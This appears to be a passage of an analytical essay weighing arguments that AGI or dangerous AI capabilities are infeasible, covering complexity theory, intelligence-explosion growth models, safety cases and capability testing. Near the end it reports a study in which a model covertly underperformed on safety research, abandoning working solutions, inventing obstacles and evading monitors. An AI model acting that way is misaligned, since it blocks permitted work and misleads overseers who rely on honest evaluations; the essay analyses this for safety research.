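Another defence is that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer has to be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy notes that Iris van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. But the restriction excludes very little, and even allows a distribution in which people mostly utter ungrammatical gibberish.

Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. An alternative is to look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. One candidate is computing a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. A person can compute one by hand, and no known method could learn the function from its inputs and outputs alone. But Guerzhoy points out that the person's written working might make the learning problem much easier, and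 that code for such functions probably exists already. A learner that has seen the code can run it. The repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, the patterns that a learning method is built to find most readily. Convolutional networks learn images well because their design suits the structure of images, and some other design might suit human behaviour.

Hirahara's theorem raises a further difficulty, unrelated to human data. In Hirahara's hard examples, the perfect program computes a simple function that reports whether an odd number of certain positions in the string contain a 1. Hirahara remarks that such a function is easy to find from samples using Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations. It is hard to decide whether the function has an unusually short description. But it can always be written down in about n bits, one for each position, so the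 examples are hard only if the limit on program length is below roughly n, the length of a single situation. Van Rooij and colleagues treat this limit as computer memory and say Ingenia can buy more. A little more would make these examples easy, and real language models are vastly longer than any prompt they are given.

A sceptic could avoid this by using a different theorem. Hirahara notes that, under assumptions from cryptography, researchers can prove that learning is hard with no comparable limit on program length. But the data in such proofs come from something like a cipher, so Guerzhoy's objection would fully apply.

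The low bar is also a problem because existing language models seem to clear it. They predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even after very long passages, and choosing the next word is a human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that existing systems fail to meet their standard and are "wrong in exponentially many situations", but so would a highly accurate system be. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations 1,000 bits long, so a system that got 99% of them right would still be wrong in about 10²⁹⁹.

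Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Their case against inevitability doesn't depend on the theorem. The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. The reply's title now has "intractable" in place of "impossible".

### Worst cases and the cases that matter

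NP-hardness describes the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and the usual conjectures hold, every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or of no interest to anyone.

The standard example of a hard problem with easy special cases is satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to decide whether a logical formula with n variables, each either true or false, can be made true by some choice of their values. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly solve even large instances of 2-SAT, the version in which the formula is a list of conditions that each involve only two variables. Guerzhoy compares van Rooij and colleagues to someone who declares a particular formula intractable because SAT is hard in general, without checking whether that formula is one of the easy ones.

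Protein structure prediction is a more consequential example. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models that confine the chain to a grid. DeepMind's AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well enough for biologists to rely on. Natural proteins are far from a random sample of possible chains, because evolution has favoured ones that fold reliably. The hardness theorem is correct, but anyone who used it in 2015 to rule out good protein prediction would have been wrong.

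Progress of this kind is common enough that complexity theorists have a name for it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, describes "Optiland", a world in which AI and other advances deliver most of the benefits of a fast method for every NP problem, while encryption stays unbroken. Complexity theory is of practical use in judging whether AI could break encryption, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that the theory has nothing practical to offer about the limits of AI. A cipher is useless if only some of its keys are hard to break, so cryptographers choose problems that they believe are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. If capability C is "reading everyone's encrypted messages", their evidence therefore covers the cases that matter, although they have not proved that C is infeasible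 either.

Evolution offers another way to test a hardness argument. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) reasons that if a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, then either producing them was tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened. Someone who insists it was intractable might therefore do better to doubt the conjectures behind the hardness argument than to believe in such an unlikely event. This choice seems too stark, because a problem can be intractable in general while one instance of it is manageable, and evolution had billions of years to produce just one intelligent species. But that helps the sceptic very little, since AI developers also need to solve only their own instance of the problem.

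### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many impossibility arguments in computer science depend on conjectures, and in October 2026 one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false. ETH was about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but ETH held that the worst case would always take exponential time, at least 2^(an) steps for some fixed number a above zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short statement of the hypothesis for non-specialists.

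OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with another. An internal Claude model discovered this second refutation, which also has a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough formulas the algorithm takes less time than any exponential bound of the kind ETH required. It also counts how many solutions a formula has.

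The refutation undercut many conditional lower bounds, which have the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least so long". The problems may still be hard, but these results are no longer evidence that they are. One of these results, by Rahul Ilango, is close to the theorem van Rooij and colleagues used. It shows that, if ETH is true, it is hard to find the smallest circuit that computes a partly specified function. But Hirahara had already proved in 2022, without assuming ETH, that the same problem is NP-hard, and that proof still stands.

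P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution, remains open. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting ETH doesn't establish that P equals NP. A running time such as n^(log n) grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial, so 3-SAT could be easier than ETH implied and still have no polynomial-time solution.

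The Ingenia theorem rests on Hirahara's proof, by randomised reductions, that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, and not on ETH. To conclude that no fast method exists, van Rooij and colleagues also need the conjecture that randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Guerzhoy lists this conjecture among the widely believed but unproven assumptions behind such arguments, and the refutation did not affect it.

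Their description of the consequences is more open to challenge. They write that scaling up to human-level complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, but NP-hardness by itself doesn't imply that. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ of them, which is impractical. A method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 2 × 10¹³, which an ordinary computer can finish within hours, yet both count as intractable. ETH was the standard reason for expecting hard problems to behave like the first case, and that reason is no longer available. The claim about data had little support to begin with. The number of programs of length K is limited, so a number of samples roughly proportional to K is enough to pick out a good one given unlimited time to search, and the difficulty in Hirahara's examples lies in that search.

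The refutation also doesn't show that formerly hard problems are now easy. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula has to be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every combination. The faster of its two versions needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula, so the algorithm makes no difference to anyone trying to solve a real problem. Asymptotic theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Whether they show that a task is hard or easy, they may tell us nothing about problems of any size people will meet.

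### Human-like and dangerous

Even if someone repaired the Ingenia theorem so that it applied to real human data and problems of realistic size, it would show only that nobody can feasibly produce a human-like program by learning from samples of human behaviour. The AI risk argument depends on a different claim.

A dangerous system doesn't have to be human-like. AI-by-Learning counts a behaviour as a success only if a human might have shown it, so a chess program that found moves no grandmaster would consider would score badly, as would a system that hacked in ways no person had thought of. Developers can also train a system on things other than human behaviour, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, computer games or the results of laboratory experiments, and reward whatever works.

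Some dangerous systems could also be narrow. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building cognition piece by piece can't help, because anyone who could build all the pieces and assemble them in polynomial time would have solved the whole problem in polynomial time. This argument doesn't rule out building one excellent piece that nobody can combine with the others, and that piece might be dangerous enough by itself if it designs pathogens.

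Other impossibility results make the outlook worse. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites work by Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot accurately predict everything a smarter agent will do. If he is right, the limit applies to the people trying to keep AI safe rather than to the AI. His argument needs the same scrutiny as the others. Operators may not need to predict every action if they can predict whether any of them will be catastrophic.

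### Chaos, molecules and brains

Arguments from physics usually start from the difficulty of prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, then an observer whose initial error is e₀, and who can tolerate an error of E, can predict the system for

d × log₂(E/e₀) days.

The length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so long forecasts require extremely precise measurements. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days to the forecast, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. Greater intelligence doesn't change this relationship, so a superintelligence couldn't forecast the weather on a particular afternoon next year, or foresee how a long chain of human decisions will turn out.

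That rules out a planner that can foresee everything, as in some of the more sensational AI scenarios, but a planner can be effective without such foresight. A pilot lands a plane through unpredictable turbulence by watching what happens and correcting. Some disasters can be caused with hardly any prediction. Nobody can say in advance who will catch a new virus in its third week, but if each infected person infects three others on average, the epidemic will grow. Human plotters and generals have always faced the same limits on prediction, and some have still killed millions.

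Chaos might still lower the conditional risk a little, because a system that can't work everything out in advance has to experiment. Experiments take time and can attract attention, though how much this helps depends on whether anyone is watching.

The difficulty of exact simulation raises a similar issue. To describe the quantum state of N interacting particles, each with two possible states, a conventional computer needs about 2^N numbers. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So no conventional computer will ever simulate a large molecule exactly by this method, let alone a cell. Chemists instead use approximations that are good enough for the purpose, then make the molecule and test it. An AI system with access to a laboratory, or to people who will follow its instructions, could do the same. So although the limit applies to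 a system that designs a perfect weapon by calculation alone, it hardly affects one that suggests fifty candidates for someone to test.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can write down and solve the equations for a brain's 10²⁶ particles. They may well be right about the equations, but their conclusion also requires that a machine can match human intelligence only by using such a model. Engineers have built machines that beat people at chess, translate between languages and prove theorems without one. Each of these abilities is narrower than AGI, so the examples don't refute Landgrebe and Smith, but they do show that being unable to model the brain doesn't by itself make it impossible to build a machine that does what people do.

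In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) make a more careful argument about explanation. They argue that even if the mind is entirely physical, complexity could under certain conditions prevent anyone from ever deriving its higher-level features from the lower-level ones. AGI could still arrive if this is true, because building something doesn't require explaining it in that sense. Developers already train neural networks whose inner workings they understand only in part.

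Other sceptics appeal to the limits of hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers approaches the question through "the physical reality of computation". Physics does limit computation. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics permit human-level intelligence in a small, warm object. A physical argument against AGI therefore has to be about the machines that people know how to make and how much those can improve at a price someone will pay, which makes it a claim that AGI is infeasible in practice or by a certain date.

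A hard limit on AI capability above human level is quite plausible, and it would rule out some of the grander visions of superintelligence. But it would make people safe only if it lay below every dangerous capability. None of these arguments establishes a limit that low, and even a limit at the level of a gifted human would not settle what millions of such systems could do together.

### "More intelligent" has no single meaning

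Some critics think the idea of superintelligence is too confused to be feasible or infeasible. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that fears about AI rest on intuitions about "intelligence", which has no technical definition, and recommends computational complexity as a firmer foundation. Adams, who helped start the AI lab FAIR in 2013, has a point about the vocabulary, because people talk about AI becoming ten times more intelligent as if intelligence had a standard unit of measurement.

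The objection is strongest when each system is better at a different skill. Suppose one system scores 90 for hacking and 20 for persuasion, while another scores 60 and 70. Which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each skill gets, and there may be no right answer. But a third system that scores 95 and 80 beats both however we weight the skills. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes a system like the third, far ahead of humans in almost every field, so it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

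Arguments about runaway self-improvement are more vulnerable because they often treat intelligence as one quantity that rises with each generation. Restating them in terms of a particular skill, such as how quickly a system finds ways to train better systems, makes them clearer but narrower. A system that gets much better at AI research may not get better at persuasion, so anyone who claims it will has to give a reason.

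Some people make a more mathematical version of the objection, concluding from the No Free Lunch theorems that general intelligence can't exist. The theorems imply that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, but the real world's problems are not a random draw from all possible problems. Guerzhoy found the same gap between arbitrary data and human behaviour. For example, if a learner has to answer yes or no in three cases it hasn't seen, there are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely, every learner gets 1.5 right on average, whatever it learned before. If real problems were like this, a physicist would be no better than chance at predicting where a ball will land.

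The vagueness of "intelligence" is also a problem for sceptics. Guerzhoy argues that nobody can prove human-like AI intractable without a precise definition of "human-like". Similarly, a proof that machines can never be more intelligent than people would need a definition of "intelligent". Both sides can avoid the word by naming the capability they have in mind. For example, engineers can investigate whether an AI system can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software faster than the operators can fix them.

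## Checking evidence from trends, tests and expert opinion

Most people who think an AI capability is out of reach argue from the growth of some quantity, from tests that AI systems have failed, or from expert opinion, rather than from a theorem. Such evidence can justify giving the capability a low probability, sometimes a very low one, but it can't show that the capability is infeasible in principle.

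Recursive self-improvement is the capability that people most often dispute in this way. In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that it would end in an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. A mild form already exists, since programmers at AI companies use AI to write code. People disagree about whether it will accelerate into the explosion Good predicted.

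### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes a detailed philosophical case against the view that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. On this view, humanity's fate would then depend on how it deals with the machines. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the assumptions about growth.

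Those assumptions are very strong. An intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubled every two years would take 20 years. Advocates therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, which accelerates so fast that it reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

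Hyperbolic curves have fitted real data before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth did accelerate for much of the twentieth century, and the total rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

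Thorstad expects AI to slow down too, partly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

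Growth can also hit a bottleneck. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at 90%, the speed-up can never exceed ten, however large s gets. Chip factories, mines and power stations are plausible candidates for the part that stays slow. Physics adds limits of its own, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across.

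Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

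Thorstad's argument is about the burden of proof. It doesn't show that an explosion is physically impossible, and he doesn't claim that it does. Explosive growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary prediction that needs excellent evidence, and Thorstad finds the leading arguments for it thin. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, relied on a single comparison between Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, and an average person, whose designs led to little. That comparison comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

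Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence improves as the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the next improvement is. Suppose effort grows in proportion to intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. To support the second assumption, Bostrom supposed that computers had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But according to Thorstad's figures, the effort put into chip research was rising steeply throughout.

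### The returns-to-research condition

Thorstad's examples show that improvements get harder to find, but a self-improving system also gets better at finding them. In the comments on *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, one reader pointed out that progress can accelerate even as each doubling gets harder, if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty.

Economists describe the returns to research with a number r, defined so that each doubling of research input multiplies the output that matters by 2^r. If r is 1, doubling the input doubles the output, and if r is 2, the output quadruples. Self-improvement accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

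To see why, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. Let F be the research input. In the standard model,

growth rate of A = constant × F^λ × A^(−β).

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra research effort adds. Now let AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so F is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. Since r in this model equals λ/β, that is the same as saying that r exceeds 1.

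Small differences in r compound. For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half months. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and the tenth takes almost five years. In the first case the model implies infinitely many doublings within eight years. That can't happen, so the model must break down at some point, and the practical question is how much efficiency will have improved by then.

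Thorstad's example of chips passes the test. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Returns were still well above the threshold even though the research became far less productive. No explosion followed because people were doing the research, and their number did not grow with the number of transistors.

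This makes Thorstad's case depend more on the claim that intelligence grows slowly, because r depends on which output one measures. The right output is whatever feeds back into research. If having more AI researchers is nearly as good as having cleverer ones, software efficiency is a reasonable measure. The reader who answered Thorstad thought that "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour" would matter a great deal even without orders of magnitude more intelligence. But adding more researchers can only help so much. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

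Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r in two ways. Using published papers as the research input, they got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all with wide uncertainty. They also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Over that period the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Converted into continuous growth rates, and with computing given two-thirds of the weight, their figures imply

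r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

That is almost exactly on the threshold, so which side it falls on is not meaningful. The two-thirds figure is a guess based on how AI companies divide their research spending between computers and people.

Both estimates come from a time when computing power and staff grew together. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the chips available for experiments stayed about the same. If research input is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour, then doubling L alone raises the input by only 26%. An explosion would then require r to exceed 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below that. If no amount of extra labour can replace experiments, no value of r would produce an explosion.

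This is the best quantitative argument against a software-only explosion, but it is not very strong. OpenAI's staff also borrow ideas from universities, whose research effort has probably grown more slowly, so counting that effort would raise r. The model errs in the other direction by setting no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill think the question can't be settled with existing data, and propose experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much less they discover with fewer chips. A commenter on their essay doubted that this would help much and wanted to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for so many examples.

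People who expect an intelligence explosion don't necessarily expect an unlimited one. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. These estimates are far from Bostrom's 18 months to infinity. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, an account of a 2026 Google DeepMind report on routes to superintelligence, describes two possible curves, one that rises steeply and one that flattens when experiments or chip production can't keep pace.

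How much this matters to the risk depends on how advanced AI must be to become dangerous. On Chalmers' version, Thorstad's hypothesis requires acceleration to last until AI is as far above people as people are above mice. A reader of *Summary* asked why more than a few days of acceleration should be necessary. A defender of the paper answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. That is a fair defence of the paper, which is about the singularity. It is much less reassuring about a system that can design a pathogen, since a burst worth three years of progress might be enough to produce such a system.

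### Self-improvement at Google in 2026

Some sceptics argue from the historical record rather than from models. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that sixty years after Good's prediction there were "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion, and that people had devised every major new AI architecture of recent years. But for nearly all of those sixty years no machine could contribute to AI research, so the record is barely a test of Good's prediction.

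El Louadi also presents a graph of smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of the sudden upturn that an explosion would cause. El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known formula for how performance improves with computing power, rather than plotting measured results. The line would therefore look smooth whether or not AI had been speeding up its own development.

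*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) still made the sceptic's case in September 2026. The most interesting evidence since then has come from Google, and at first sight it is contradictory.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

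The same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models working together on the next version. Vihan Jain, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, wrote that teams refining new models had gone from requesting chips to requesting time on Argon. 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese account of these remarks, also quotes a Google safety report, according to which people still had to review code changes before submission. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu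 did not claim that the loop runs by itself.

Google has reasons to emphasize self-improvement to customers and investors, and to downplay it to anyone worried about losing control. But both accounts could be accurate. In the model above, if β is positive, research input has to keep growing to hold progress at a steady rate. AI could be supplying much of that growing input, and so be a major factor in the gains, while the rate of progress stays flat.

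The bottleneck formula suggests why a lot of automation may speed up development only a little. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that all code changes take equal time, and that AI now handles 12% of them alone and instantly but gives no help with the other 88%. Development would then be only about 1.14 times as fast (1/0.88). AI does help with the 88%, so the true figure could be much higher, but the example shows why "AI writes most of our code" is weak evidence of how much faster development has become.

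The sign to watch for is the capability index rising faster without faster growth in spending on computing power. Google DeepMind had not seen this by October. METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic is evidence in the other direction, so the evidence from inside the industry is split. It fits an r somewhat below 1 about as well as an r somewhat above 1.

### Arguing from inability

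Tests measure a capability more directly than trends do. AI companies use them to support a safety case, an engineering term for a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The simplest argument in their scheme, inability, is that the system can't cause a catastrophe. If that holds, nobody needs to show that it wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop it. In the same year, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

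The argument begins with a threat model, a specific account of who might do what harm and how. One of Google DeepMind's threat models for AI research, described in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025), is that AI progress could become too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up. The company derives two capabilities from this and related threat models, speeding up AI research and automating it, and has set a critical level for each.

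Testers can't check most threat models by trying them out, so they need proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that a system would have to be able to do if it could do the dangerous one. Someone worried about attacks on hospital networks might test whether a system can break into a simulated network with the defences turned off. If it can't, it presumably can't break into a defended hospital network either. But failing the proxy proves nothing if the proxy is harder than the real attack or tests a step an attacker could skip.

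Testers have to make a strong effort to draw an ability out before concluding that a system lacks it. They might give the system better tools, train it further on similar tasks, let it run for longer and allow many attempts. Without that effort, a test can miss abilities the system has. Even a thorough test rules out less than people expect. If a system fails a task 30 times out of 30, its real success rate could still be as high as about 10% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

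For the argument to hold, the system should also fail by a wide enough margin that better prompts, new tools or some extra training after its release won't close the gap. The margin needed depends on how fast those things improve, so the tester also has to look at trends.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 system card (the document in which a company describes a model's tests and safeguards), shows how companies combine the argument that a model is incapable of harm with other arguments. It lists three kinds of proxy task for cybersecurity: puzzles in which the model breaks into deliberately weak software, a benchmark built on publicly known security flaws, and a simulated network. It also has a section on tests for AI self-improvement, but its safeguards chapter covers only biology and cybersecurity. A company adds safeguards against a misuse when it is no longer confident that the model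 is incapable of it, so this suggests that OpenAI still relied on inability for self-improvement but no longer relied on it alone for biology and cybersecurity.

This usually happens to inability arguments, because each new model needs a new one. Developers can't keep relying on the old argument by keeping the next model private, because others catch up. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. If today's top closed models already have a dangerous ability, showing that open-weight models lack it offers reassurance for only about half a year.

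Mantell and Stewart also describe an experiment in which Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace its staff by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The verdict was "not yet". This is good evidence about those models in October 2026, but it doesn't show that later models will also fall short.

### How test scores mislead

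AI can quickly go from failing a test to nearly mastering it, as happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched its most difficult level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem that no earlier AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The 5% score was therefore not a reliable sign that research-level mathematics was beyond AI.

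Low benchmark scores are hard to interpret partly because scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly at the bottom, fast in the middle and slowly again near the top, even when the underlying ability improves at a constant pace. A common way to straighten the curve is to convert the score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, FrontierMath scores went from −2.9 to 3.7. If the improvement was steady on that scale, a rise from 1% to 5% would have taken three or four months, and the rise from 5% to 95% about a year. A system that scores near zero may be nowhere close to the steep part of the curve or a few months from it, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

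Scores near the top of the curve mislead in the opposite way. El Louadi argues that AI research has hit diminishing returns because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But the best scores were around the middle of the scale in 2021 and near the top by 2025, when few points were left to gain. If log-odds rise at a constant rate, a system scoring 50% gains points about five times as fast as one scoring 95%. That difference alone would account for the whole slowdown in El Louadi's figures. The rise in spending does suggest that progress is getting more expensive, but MMLU is a poor measure of how much more.

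Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In October 2026, Epoch AI found flaws in three of the four benchmarks it had enough information to grade. Wrong answer keys can make a model look weaker than it is, and questions that leaked into its training data can make it look stronger.

A model may also do less than it can. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. To check, they gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research, and about 16% when told it was research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with signs of ethical doubt about the tasks, and it grew during reinforcement learning,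 the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

These were not tests for dangerous capabilities, so they don't show that any particular inability argument is false. But they do undermine a premise that all such arguments share, that a model which fails a task has tried to do it. A task about building weapons seems at least as likely to provoke ethical doubts as one about safety research. OpenAI found the gap by comparing scores under two descriptions of a task, and testers of dangerous capabilities could do the same by disguising a task's purpose. But if a model held back equally under both descriptions, the scores would match and the testers wouldn't notice that it was holding back.

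Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that a failed test reflects a real lack of capability, and should treat an unexplained low score as a reason for more testing. When the question is whether a capability is possible at all, people can learn far more from a success than from a failure, because one verified success disproves the claim that AI can never do it, however many earlier tests failed.

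### What AI researchers think

When neither trends nor tests are decisive, people often ask experts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a survey for its March 2025 report, *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

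The respondents were judging one way of reaching AGI, though sceptics often cite this figure as if three-quarters of researchers thought AGI impossible. A researcher who thinks larger versions of existing models won't be enough, but expects somebody to find the missing idea within ten years, could consistently answer "very unlikely". The word "current" also dates the question. In early 2025 it was unclear whether it included systems trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which were new, and it certainly didn't include whatever companies have added since.

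The 76% figure also does not translate directly into a probability. For example, if those who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" would on average give scaling a 20% chance, and everyone else 60%, the average for the whole group would be about 30%. That is a substantial chance for a capability that could be dangerous.

Researchers at the leading companies have a very different view. According to 凤凰网, the firm Gladstone AI interviewed researchers from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report in October 2026, and most of them expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. These researchers have seen unreleased models that academics have not. But they also work for companies whose value depends on AI progress, and people who doubt that AI will soon build itself are less likely to take such jobs. Their prediction was also about when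 self-improvement would begin, so it is compatible with an r below 1 and a process that soon stops.

The record of expert opinion on AI should make both camps modest. Researchers have recently erred mostly by being too sceptical, as with the Millennium Prize Problems, but a survey can't show whether their next error will be in the same direction. It can help identify people worth questioning. A researcher who says that current methods lack something essential may be able to name it, such as the ability to learn from a handful of examples or remember last month's work. Others can then test that specific claim.

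## Allowing for the chance that the infeasibility argument is wrong

Even careful readers miss errors, so it is a mistake to rely completely on an infeasibility argument just because a careful check found no fault in it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sets out a way to allow for this when the argument is about a catastrophe. The paper points out that when a scientific report gives the probability of a disaster, that probability is always conditional on the report's own argument being sound.

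Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X|A), and the reader has to estimate the rest.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe seems unlikely, so the reader gives that one in a thousand too. Then

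P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe happened, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

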